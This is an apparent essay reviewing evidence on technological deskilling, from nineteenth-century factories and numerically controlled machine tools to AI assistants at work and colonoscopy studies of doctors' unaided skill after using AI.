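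They found that a powered machine raised the chance of deskilling by about ten percentage points. Since 55% of operations had one, machinery accounts for 5.6 of the 35.7 percentage points of deskilling, or about 16%. This assumes that the wording predicts deskilling only through machinery. That may not hold, because a manager could also have given repetitive work like stitching to a cheaper worker with a hand tool. In that case, even 16% would be too high.

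A second analysis, of 3,871 operations, brought in other differences between workshops and factories.

| Difference between factory and workshop | Share of deskilling it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Finer division of labor | 46% |
| Larger quantities produced | 17% |
| More recent date of the factory figures | 11% |
| Powered machinery | 8% |

The average worker performed almost half of the operations that went into a product in hand production, compared with 9% in the factory. Someone who stitches only one seam has much less to learn than someone who makes the whole shoe, whether the stitching is done by hand or by a steam-powered machine.

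Atack and colleagues don't claim that the 46% is a causal effect, because they had no instrument for the division of labor. The two causes also overlap, because if a machine is quicker to learn than the hand skill, buying machines gives an owner a reason to divide the work more finely. But work was already being divided more finely before steam power became widespread, and the deskilling of operations that used no power is hard to explain without the division of labor. The survey probably exaggerates overall deskilling, since Wright's agents sought out the most advanced factories of their day. The analysis also leaves out operations that existed only in the factory, because they had no hand version to compare with.

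### Manufacturing was not the whole economy

Census records show a similar decline in craft work across American manufacturing. Katz and Margo (2014), in *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, found that the share of skilled blue-collar workers fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the share of operatives and laborers rose by only seven. Most of the remaining ten points must have gone to white-collar workers, because larger factories serving distant markets needed managers and clerks. These factories also needed engineers and mechanics to install and repair the machines.

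Over the same period, the economy as a whole developed quite differently.

| Share of workers, 1850–1910 | Manufacturing | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill jobs | Rose | Rose |
| Middle-skill jobs, including artisans | Fell | Steady |
| Low-skill jobs | Rose | Fell |

The main reason is that people were leaving farms. A farm laborer who became a factory operative lowered the average skill level in manufacturing, but he lost no skill himself and may well have gained some. Katz and Margo point out that operatives had real skills, although these took much less time to learn than an artisan's trade. An artisan whose work the factory took over could reasonably have called the same change deskilling.

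England is a less encouraging case. In *Human capital formation from occupations* (2017), de Pleijt and Weisdorf classified the occupations of more than 30,000 English men between 1550 and 1850. The share in unskilled work rose from about 20% in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40% in the early nineteenth. Semi-skilled manual work declined, while the share of highly skilled workmen, such as those who built machines, rose modestly. Steam engines were rare for most of the period, and they found the same trend in agriculture, where land ownership was becoming more concentrated. This fits the American evidence that owners could deskill work by how they organised it, even with little machinery.

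### Computers and the tasks that follow rules

By the early twentieth century, new machinery in American factories tended to raise demand for educated workers rather than replace them. Economists attribute this partly to electricity and continuous production, which cut the need for people to feed and tend machines. Computers later affected workers more selectively. Autor, Levy and Murnane gave the usual explanation in the early 2000s, arguing that economists should look at the separate tasks in a job rather than the job as a whole.

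A computer could take over a task if a programmer could write down every step as a rule. Adding up a column of figures is routine in this sense, even though it takes some education, and so is checking a payment against an account. Calming an angry customer or finding out why two sets of accounts disagree is not. Driving a van through traffic wasn't routine either, although most adults can do it. So whether a computer could do a task didn't depend on how hard people found it. As computers became cheaper, they replaced clerks and machine operators in routine tasks and made managers and engineers more productive in their non-routine work. They could do little of the work in low-paid manual and service jobs. Since the late 1980s, middle-skill jobs in the United States have declined relative to both high-skill and low-skill jobs.

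Even so, the theory doesn't determine what happens to a particular job. In *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a study of two floors of a large bank, Autor, Levy and Murnane found that computerisation leaves many tasks unchanged, and that managers strongly influence how those tasks are grouped into jobs.

### Craft workers since the 1950s

*Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2020) found that factory craft work continued to decline almost everywhere long after the age of steam. Kunst distinguished craft workers, who understand the materials, the tools and every stage of production, from machine operators and laborers. In a textile mill, for example, a loom fixer sets up and repairs the looms, while a weaver runs them and reports faults to the fixer. Loom fixers typically earned about 27% more than weavers in the early 1950s and about 2% more by 2008.

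Kunst finds that the average pay advantage of craft workers over other production workers across 86 countries fell from about 37% in the 1950s to 9% in the 2000s. In 44 countries with suitable data, the number of craft workers per other production worker in manufacturing also fell, from 4.9, typically in the mid-1970s, to 1.4 about 35 years later. A greater supply of craft workers might have lowered their relative pay, but it should have raised their share of jobs. The fall in both suggests that employers needed craft skills less. The decline was associated with heavier use of machinery, though Kunst does not prove that machinery caused it.

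His figures also show that deskilling and upskilling can happen in the same factories at the same time. The craft share of manufacturing employment fell by about four percentage points per decade, while the shares of white-collar jobs and less skilled production jobs each rose by about two. A researcher who only compared white-collar with blue-collar work would see upskilling but miss the equally large shift toward less skilled production jobs.

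Most of these gains and losses probably went to different people. Roughly a quarter of craft workers had finished secondary school, about the same share as other production workers, so they must have learned most of their distinctive skills through apprenticeships and on the job. White-collar jobs required considerably more education, so a young person who left school early could not easily take one instead of a craft job. Kunst also found little sign that other production workers were acquiring new marketable skills comparable to the old crafts. He infers this from pay and schooling, so his evidence may miss skills that employers would not pay for.

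### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that the fortunes of accounting clerks and inventory clerks moved in opposite directions after 1980, although both groups spent much of their time on routine tasks that year and seemed likely to be harmed by computers.

| United States | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
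| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, 1980 (adjusted for inflation) | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 (adjusted for inflation) | $18.17 | $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a later essay by Autor and Thompson, attributes the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the easy part of the work, and left the clerks to reconcile difficult accounts and solve problems. In the stockroom, scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had needed the most training, and left workers mainly with counting and stocking.

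Autor and Thompson's theory assumes that people who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. It also assumes that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If a machine takes over the hardest task, people who cannot do it can now enter the occupation, and their competition pushes pay down. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers already there spend their time on work that fewer others can do, and their pay rises. The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Proofreading, for example, is a chore for a professor but part of an editorial assistant's expertise.

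The theory explains what happened to stockroom workers better than what happened to accounting clerks. Under its assumptions, an accounting clerk in 1980 could already do the hardest part of the job, so it isn't obvious why removing the easy part would disqualify anyone. In practice, some clerks may have only done the filing. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge a simpler possibility, that software let fewer clerks do all the accounting customers wanted.

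They tested the theory on 303 American occupations by comparing official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018. They rated the expertise each task required by the vocabulary used to describe it, assuming that rare words from a recognisable field, such as plumbing or ornithology, indicate specialised knowledge. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18%. Employment tended to fall in occupations that came to need more expertise and grow in those that came to need less. Occupations that gained tasks also gained workers, an effect separate from that of expertise.

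This helps to explain why pay sometimes rose in occupations with many routine tasks, even as employment in them fell. Autor, Levy and Murnane's account predicted the fall in employment but left the rise in pay unexplained. Routine tasks were the hardest part of some of these jobs, such as repetitive assembly work, but only supporting chores in others.

Vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill, though. Different people wrote the two sets of descriptions four decades apart, so a job may seem to have become more technical only because its official description uses more technical language. The researchers matched tasks by meaning to avoid mistaking a change in wording for a change in the work, but this method can't detect tasks that the descriptions left out.

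As at the Boston bakery, the change helped newcomers and hurt people who had already learned the work. Nearly a million more people worked as inventory clerks in 2018 than in 1980.

### What job titles leave out

Social scientists had argued over such evidence since the 1970s. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, rejected the claim by Braverman and his followers that capitalism was making the workforce less and less skilled. He used their account of computers in clerical work to show weaknesses in their methods. More generally, researchers who study a single workplace may see how a new system changes the jobs there but miss new jobs elsewhere. Spenner's *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983) had found that case studies showed large swings in skill in both directions, while studies of the whole economy showed little net change. But large gains and losses can cancel out in national averages.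 Vallas (1990), in *The Concept of Skill*, defended case studies partly for that reason, though he accepted that they cannot measure how the mix of jobs is changing.

Attewell also pointed out that most national studies give each occupation a single skill rating, so they cannot detect a change within an occupation unless somebody rates it again. Kunst describes such a change in American printing between 1931 and 1978. Compositors, who set the type, had once needed long apprenticeships. Their work became much simpler when a new machine could set type from perforated tape sent by another shop, but their job title stayed the same.

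The Hand and Machine Labor results depend on job titles too. The most common title in the survey was "machine hand", which Atack and colleagues always counted as semi-skilled, though some machines must have been harder to run than others. If operatives developed skills on the job that the title doesn't reflect, 36% is an overestimate even for these products.

Handel (2000), in *Trends In Direct Measures Of Job Skill Requirements*, used surveys that asked American workers about their own jobs between 1969 and 1985. In 1969, a quarter said their job needed no more than eight years of schooling. The share in jobs that needed less than a high school education then fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year. Craft workers, operatives and service workers reported some of the fastest increases in the schooling their jobs required, and Handel found no sign of deskilling within any broad occupational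 group.

That seems to contradict Kunst, who found craft skills losing value during the same years. Both findings can be right, because schooling is a poor measure of what a loom fixer knows. The surveys also asked how long an average person would need to learn the job, and the answers hardly changed between 1976 and 1985. About a quarter of jobs took less than a month to learn. Some workers may also have reported their own schooling rather than what the job required. When people changed both occupation and industry, their answers about required education still resembled their earlier ones more than one might expect.

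None of these measures covers discretion. The National Research Council's *The Changing Nature of Work* (1999) observed that official occupational categories reveal little about how much control workers have over their jobs. Some American manufacturers were giving production teams decisions that supervisors used to make, and others were using digital controls to centralise those decisions, but a census would record the same occupations in both.

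The trend in workers' discretion can also change within one industry. Vallas (1988), in *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, found that jobs in the American communications industry became more skilled between 1950 and 1980, but that in more recent years workers in the more automated workplaces had less autonomy.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Autor and Thompson expect AI to change jobs in both the ways that computers changed clerical work. For a senior software engineer, an AI assistant takes over easier tasks, such as standard code and routine debugging, and leaves more time for design. For a junior engineer, it takes over the expert task, which is writing working code. Their theory predicts higher pay for the senior and lower pay for the junior, possibly with more junior jobs as people without deep technical skills enter the field. The effect on a job can also reverse.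 Inventory systems removed much of the thinking from Amazon's warehouse jobs, but robots may now take over the physical work and leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

It is therefore still useful to ask which tasks machines take over, but the answer has become harder to predict. In 1980 an economist could make a reasonable guess by identifying the tasks that followed rules, but that test doesn't work for AI that learns from examples. The theory also depends on machines always leaving some necessary work for people. In chess and Go, teams of people and computers beat either alone for a while, until computers became so good that the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

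Autor and Thompson are fairly optimistic about training. If AI removes the junior jobs in which people used to learn, they expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to fill the gap, because firms cannot all rely on hiring people who gained their experience elsewhere. Kunst's evidence is a reason for caution, since factory craft jobs taught skills to people with little schooling, and nothing comparable seems to have replaced them for production workers over five decades of decline in those jobs.

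If Wright's nineteenth-century factories are any guide, the way an employer divides the remaining work could also matter at least as much to workers' skills as what the AI can do. An insurer might have AI draft every claims decision, one employee check the figures and another telephone the customer. Each employee would then need to know less than a claims handler who dealt with the whole case, even if the AI was no better than a competent trainee.

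The historical record can't show whether AI users will keep their own abilities. An artisan who lost his hand skill after moving to a machine and an operative who never learned it would both appear in Wright's tables as machine hands.

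## Whether the machine's design or the employer's choice decides: computer-controlled machine tools

The factory owners in Wright's survey often deskilled work by dividing it into smaller tasks, whether or not they bought a new machine. If employers can use any technology however they like, building AI differently will achieve little. Machine tools, which cut metal into parts, are the best historical test of whether they can, because engineers in the 1940s developed two rival ways of automating them. One relied on a skilled machinist to prepare the work, and the other moved the planning to an office.

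The office-based method became the standard. In *Forces of Production*, Noble (2011) argues that it won partly because managers wanted to take control away from the shop floor. People in the industry have disputed this argument since the book first came out in 1984.

### Recording a machinist or writing a program

A machinist at an ordinary lathe reads a drawing, decides the order of the cuts, sets the speed of the machine and how fast the tool moves through the metal, and adjusts both as he works. The two methods automated this work in different ways.

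| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the tape | A machinist, at the machine | A programmer, usually in an office |
| How | Makes the first part by hand while the machine records its own movements | Works out every movement from the drawing and writes it as numbers |
| When mistakes come to light | While making the first part | In a trial run, after which the programmer corrects the tape |
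| What it can make | Anything a machinist can already make | Also some shapes that nobody can cut by hand |

Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that repeats a pianist's performance, and numerical control to a loom that follows punched cards. A recording also captures things the machinist does without thinking, such as small adjustments as the tool wears down, whereas a programmer has to anticipate and spell out everything.

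Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a working record-playback system in 1947. It repeated movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the template-copying machines then on sale. The Canadian inventor Eric Leaver demonstrated a very similar system the same year. He had rejected punched tape as too expensive and complicated.

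Neither method was designed to protect machinists. GE's engineers expected one good machinist to make the tape and unskilled operators to load and unload the machine afterwards. Holmes's boss called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Kurt Vonnegut, who worked in publicity at GE, was so alarmed that he wrote *Player Piano*, a novel about the dangers of automation. But every new part needed a new recording, so a factory using record-playback would still have needed skilled machinists. Their union could also have argued that making the tapes was machinists' work.

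### Why numerical control won

GE showed its system to machine builders, the Air Force and aircraft companies, but Noble reports only one sale, which the Air Force arranged. Even that machine soon ran on a form of numerical control, with a computer producing the tapes. When Noble asked the people involved why record-playback had failed, Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, said that it left the machinist in control of the machine, while numerical control gave control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" An engineer from a machine tool company had made the same point as a joke: "Do what I say, not what I do."

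These managers had particular reasons to care about control. GE had lost a national strike in 1946, and workers at Schenectady repeatedly walked out over the pace of work in the following years. Another GE engineer had designed an automatic grinding machine for Bethlehem Steel, which complained that its operators were deciding among themselves how many steel rolls to finish in a day. Holmes recalled that nobody told the union about the record-playback project.

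Acemoglu and colleagues describe a more general version of this incentive. Workers whose knowledge a company can't do without may earn more than they could elsewhere. Managers can then profit from making those workers easier to replace, even with a technology that lowers total output, as long as the owners' share grows by more than the total shrinks. On this account, a manager could have preferred numerical control without believing it cut metal more cheaply.

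Record-playback also drew technical objections. Small errors arose during recording and again during playback. The engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronisation, and some visitors thought a machine with about 200 electronic tubes was too complex for a shop floor. Above all, the system could only repeat what a machinist could do, and the Air Force was beginning to want aircraft parts that nobody could cut by hand. Noble answers that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs, and that GE stopped the work before its engineers could fix faults they knew how to fix. Both points seem fair, but the Air Force was an unusually important customer and cared about the remaining jobs.

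The Air Force's money may have mattered as much as managers' wish for control. GE sold its controls only to machine builders, who had little interest in making their own designs obsolete, and the Air Force was the only user powerful enough to push them. According to James Fallows, who reviewed Noble's book for The New York Review of Books, numerically controlled machines were at first so expensive that companies used them only when the Air Force subsidised the cost. Hamilton (1997) found that British firms started four projects to build automatic controllers for machine tools in the mid-1950s and abandoned them all because the expected market never appeared. British managers presumably wanted control of their shop floors too, but this was evidently not enough to sell the machines.

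B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan company that worked in the field, objected to Noble's argument in a letter to the same magazine. He wrote that small workshops had taken up numerical control because it was a practical way to make between 50 and 2,000 copies of a part. Larger batches justify a special machine, and smaller ones are cheaper to make by hand. This explains well why workshops wanted a programmable machine, but not why they ended up with numerical control, since record-playback was programmable too and the business writer John Diebold had recommended it for this kind of short run.

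Record-playback survived in robotics, which is a better reason to doubt that control explains everything. Noble notes that it was the dominant way to program industrial robots until shortly before he wrote, so managers were willing to have machines copy a worker's movements in at least some settings. His witnesses were also recalling conversations from about thirty years earlier. Their accounts are good evidence that managers wanted control and that this counted against record-playback at GE, but we can't tell from them whether numerical control would have lost without that motive.

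The choice affected workers. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines in British factories. He found that machinists had kept control of the work, and their usual pay scale, only where the factory used record-playback or another simple method of programming by hand. These methods were similar enough to the old work for unions to bargain successfully over them. But Christenson found only six record-playback machines, and he expected the arrangement to end because most firms wanted to move decisions to the planning department.

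### Machinists kept more skill than discretion

*Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (Keefe, 1991) found that as numerically controlled machines spread, the average skill level of machining jobs either fell by about 1% or did not change significantly, depending on how it was measured. Keefe used wage surveys of American companies that made nonelectrical machinery to follow 57 machining jobs over 30 years. The machines' buyers had hoped for a much larger fall in skill. Keefe concluded that the result supported neither those who expected deskilling nor those who expected the technology to make machine shops more skilled.

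An average can hide changes in particular jobs. In *Technology and Productivity*, Downs (1981) gives a machinist's account of the work in St. Louis. The machines needed correcting by hand so often that companies trained only very skilled operators to run them. But the people who set up the machines for each job may have needed less skill than before, and toolmakers had simpler fixtures to build. Acemoglu and colleagues list numerically controlled machining among the new kinds of skilled factory work that spread between 1940 and 1980.

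Inattention also has worse consequences when machines are faster. Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, quotes the manager of a factory that put components on circuit boards. Its machines had gone from inserting 5,000 components an hour to 12,000, and some newer ones inserted 120,000. "The consequences of not thinking have gone way up", the manager said. Adler expects that automation will usually raise the skill factory work requires, because companies tend to follow it with more automation and new products that someone has to understand.

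But a machinist can need nearly as much skill as before and have far fewer decisions to make. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, a 1984 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), reported on visits to seven small metalworking shops and three large manufacturers. The small shops' managers valued the machines for making complex parts and repeating them reliably. They also said they had bought the machines to cope with a shortage of machinists, by moving skill into the program, and to gain better control of the shop. Part of that control was ordinary, such as being able to predict costs before bidding for a job.

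Highly skilled machinists in these shops disliked the new machines unless they had become involved in programming them. At a large aircraft manufacturer, operators still controlled the cutting speed, but programmers made many of the other decisions. The operators had little to do but had to stay alert in case something went wrong, and they reported boredom. OTA made short visits to a few companies it had picked as leading users of automation, so its findings can't establish how common the problem was. Still, Keefe's skill measures could easily have missed this loss of discretion.

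### Who wrote the programs

In the mid-1970s manufacturers began building a computer into each machine's controls, which was called computer numerical control (CNC). A machinist could now change a program or write a new one without leaving the machine. Some employers had kept programming in an office because the equipment was there, and CNC removed that reason.

Some plants let machinists program computer-controlled machine tools and others didn't. Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, studied American plants of various sizes and found that neither Taylor's system nor full worker control described them well. Office staff and machinists shared control of the machines. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Kelley examined what distinguished the plants that gave programming to blue-collar workers, using a 1986–87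 national survey of production managers at a random sample of plants in 21 industries.

Small plants that belonged to small firms tended to give machinists the most opportunity to learn programming, even after Kelley allowed for technical and economic conditions. The technology and the market for a plant's products therefore did not fully determine how much opportunity machinists got. Small plants probably offered more because a workshop with a dozen employees has no programming department to protect, and the owner may find it cheaper to train a machinist than to hire a programmer. If so, the machinists gained skill and discretion without anyone having planned it for their benefit.

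Kuttner's experience fits this. He had never seen a workshop switch successfully to numerical control without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought such machinists gained skill because they now planned the cutting as well as doing it. But he was wrong to treat small workshops as typical. Fallows replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, and Kelley's results suggest machinists in larger plants had less chance to program it.

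OTA found the beginnings of several alternatives in the seven small shops. At least one had made a start on each of the following:

- operators who wrote their own programs;
- machinists who could edit a program while watching it run;
- training in programming, including time in the programming department;
- regular turns on conventional machines, for variety and practice.

None of these changes needed a different machine. OTA thought they were clearly feasible and might sometimes raise output, but it also observed that beyond a certain point, giving machinists more freedom conflicted with how the owners wanted to run their businesses.

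Denying machinists this freedom may have been a bad business decision. Chiles (1986) reported that small British subcontractors with highly skilled shop floors had survived a hostile economy, while companies that used numerical control to deskill their workers had shrunk dramatically. The deskilling may not have caused the decline, because a company already in trouble has a strong reason to look for cheaper workers, and the small subcontractors differed from the shrinking companies in other ways.

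### Building a lathe around the machinist

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, thought engineers should design for skill from the start. In a 1982 article that OTA quotes, he objected to breaking jobs into smaller and smaller pieces until the only sensible thing left to do was automate them. He wanted existing skills to develop into new ones as the machines changed. His group worked on a computer-controlled lathe that would let the machinist plan the cuts at the machine, using the computer to help with the calculations, instead of receiving a finished program from an office.

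Project 1217 of ESPRIT, the European Community's research program in information technology, tried to apply the same idea to a whole factory. Murphy's chapter *The ESPRIT Project* (1989), in a book edited by Rosenbrock, describes the three-year project's aim as combining human skill with the most advanced computerised manufacturing. The partners designed their system for companies that make parts in small or medium batches. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the system ran on a network of personal computers and used existing software wherever possible.

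The partners demonstrated it at three sites. Rolls-Royce had a group of lathes with automatic loading at its Leavesden plant in England, and a factory near Portsmouth used the approach to make electrical connectors. At the University of Bremen, the researchers showed software for scheduling work from the shop floor. They also built a program that let people draw a part by hand, discuss the sketch and send it to the designers' computer system.

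These demonstrations showed that such a factory could run. They did not compare it with a conventional one, and CORDIS gives no figures for output, quality or what the machinists learned. The partners expected to market products based on the project in 1990, but factories did not adopt the approach widely. This is probably in large part because, as CORDIS notes, a company installing such a system for the first time would need significant changes in its organisation, culture, training and finances. A manager could buy an ordinary CNC machine without these changes and still let the machinists program it.

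A later experiment at Rolls-Royce also suggests that changing the equipment does little by itself. For *An Evaluation of hypermedia information systems support for CNC machinists*, Butcher (2003) gave machinists their drawings and instructions on a computer kiosk instead of paper. Where the company had not divided the work up much, the kiosk supported the machinists' own decisions about as well as paper did. The machinists accepted it readily, but they had already been making those decisions.

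The psychologist Toby Wall and his colleagues instead left the machines alone and changed what operators were allowed to do. In a field study published in 1990, operators of computer-controlled machines gained the authority to deal with faults previously left to specialists. Downtime then fell on machines that had frequent faults, while more reliable machines showed little benefit. The operators also reported more job satisfaction and less pressure. A second study, published in 1992, found that downtime fell on a robotic production line after a similar change. Part of the gain seems to have come from operators learning to prevent faults, which calling a specialist sooner would not have achieved. Each study took place at a single company and involved few workers, so other changes there could have affected the results. But these gains came without redesigning the machines, so it is hard to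 blame the technology when operators have no authority to fix a fault.

Employers can also give workers discretion over the rules instead of over each task. Adler interviewed workers at NUMMI, a California car plant that General Motors and Toyota jointly owned. Procedures there fixed each job down to a tenth of a second, but the workers wrote them and could propose improvements. Even the critics he met were basically enthusiastic about the system, though they found the pace faster than under General Motors alone. Workers who can't adjust a machine during a shift can therefore still have a good deal of say over how they work, if their employer lets them change the instructions afterwards.

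### An assistant for cleaners and an app for drivers

The same question now arises with AI. A start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest have developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for low-wage workers that cleaners already use. It analyses a work order and prompts the cleaner through the tasks, repeating the prompts when necessary. For a stubborn grease stain, it might suggest a product and show a video of how to use it. It also uses computer vision to check whether the work meets the contract, and sends the cleaner back if something is missing.

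Amazon uses a phone app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and has apparently designed it to enforce central monitoring and control. The developers of another product, Empowerment Companion, want it to support workers' autonomy and confidence. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products differ little in their technology, and attribute the contrast to "intention rather than technology". They say they can't tell which approach works better, or whether employers will find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they use it like Flex.

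An employer could easily use it that way. A new cleaner may welcome the prompts and the camera, but an experienced one could have less discretion than she had with a paper list. If the employer receives every failed check and cuts her hours after the third one, she will follow the prompts whatever the developers intended.

The developers can make this harder. They could let cleaners change the order of the tasks, switch off prompts they don't need, and keep the pictures on their own phones, where a supervisor can't count them. They can also show why the assistant recommends something. Adler points out that people need some idea of how a system works to tell whether a bad result comes from a malfunction or from how they used it. Adler also notes that few designers of factory systems considered how users would adapt them. An employer can give a machinist permission to overrule a program, but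 that permission does little good if the machine doesn't let her edit the program or see what it will do next.

Developers can't give a worker the time to use these features, protect her from dismissal when she does, or stop an employer from buying something else. Record-playback made the machine depend on a skilled worker more than most designs did, and managers disliked it for that reason. In a preface written in 2010, Noble argued that alternative technologies reflect changes in power between workers and employers, but don't produce those changes on their own.

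That is too pessimistic about employers who have no strong wish for control. When CNC made it easy to program at the machine, many small workshops seem to have let their machinists do it because it suited them. A developer's choices can matter a great deal at companies like these, which will mostly use an AI assistant in whatever way is easiest, but they will matter much less at a company that wants control, as Bethlehem Steel did.

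## Whether using AI weakens or builds a worker's own skill

Giving workers discretion over AI works only if they have the skill to use it, just as letting machinists write their own programs works only if they know how. A programmer with full authority to reject an AI assistant's code can't make much use of that authority if she has forgotten how to find a fault, or never learned. Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they’re not good* cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

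Researchers test whether using AI has changed people's own skill by measuring how they perform without it. People usually do worse right after losing the AI than they did with it, but that only shows that the AI was helping. To detect a change in skill, researchers have to compare AI users' unaided performance with that of similar people who never used it, or with their own unaided performance beforehand. In these comparisons, some studies have found that AI users did worse, some have found no difference, and a few have found that they did better.

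Some of these studies look for skill loss in experts, and others for a failure to acquire skill in people new to a task.

### Colonoscopies in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of skill loss in experts is the colonoscopy study that Appiah discusses. The study measured the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share is a standard measure of quality because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

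In late 2021, four clinics in Poland began using AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the clinics were in a trial, the AI was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

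| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per patient | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per patient | 0.062 | 0.063 |

Only the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Margondai and colleagues think the other two measures are hard to reconcile with real skill loss, because neither declined significantly. Their argument is weak for adenomas per patient, which fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the main measure. The study may have been too small to confirm that decline. Their argument is stronger for advanced adenomas, the growths doctors most want to find, because the detection rate did not change. But the doctors found only about 50 of these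 before and 40 after.

A more serious problem is that the two periods differed in other ways. The later patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered detection because adenomas are much more common after 60, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, which can greatly affect what they find.

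They may well have spent less time, because the clinics had become much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that haste or tiredness could account for the lower detection rate.

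Another result from the study supports him. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before the clinics had AI. If their only problem had been dependence on the tool, their detection rate with it should have been at least as high as before. The lower rate both with and without the AI suggests that something else had changed too, such as the patients or the pace of work. This isn't conclusive, since the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance after adjusting for differences between patients, and doctors who had become less attentive might do worse even with the AI's help.

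Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that randomised trials may overstate how useful this kind of AI is. The trials compare examinations with and without it, often by the same doctors, whose unaided detection may already have fallen. This would weaken Appiah's argument, which weighs the loss of skill against a large gain in detection. These clinics showed no visible gain in detection over the period before AI.

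The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. Detection fell by 2.9 percentage points among the 14 men, which could easily be chance, but from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and doctors with unusually good results in one quarter tend to have more ordinary results in the next.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes travelled less far across the picture when AI was marking growths for them. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to put a box on the screen may search less thoroughly without it. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van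 de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They expect doctors to practise less whatever the AI does reliably and to pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel.

Whether a doctor has become careless or lost skill makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it matters a great deal for what a hospital should do. A reminder and a week without AI may correct a careless habit, but a lost skill needs retraining. In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that their study was "designed to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions".

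### Follow-up studies of colonoscopy

Two other studies have found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

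| Patients with a growth of 5 mm or more found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the rise to 39.5% among the less experienced doctors. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, these doctors' detection rate after using AI was almost the same as before. The AI helped them while it was on, but they don't seem to have gained or lost skill from using it.

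The experienced doctors are the ones to compare with those in Poland, but the evidence on them is weaker than it looks. The confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also hadn't raised these doctors' detection rate while it was on, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to depend on it. The study also leaves out the smallest growths, which AI is best at pointing out.

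Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the test may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. On this view, AI causes a lapse that fades after people stop using it.

That is plausible, but a third study makes it less so. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at a single hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Between 2021 and 2023 the doctors worked in both kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. They did not get worse at finding adenomas without AI, and those who had been good at it before AI seem to have kept improving.

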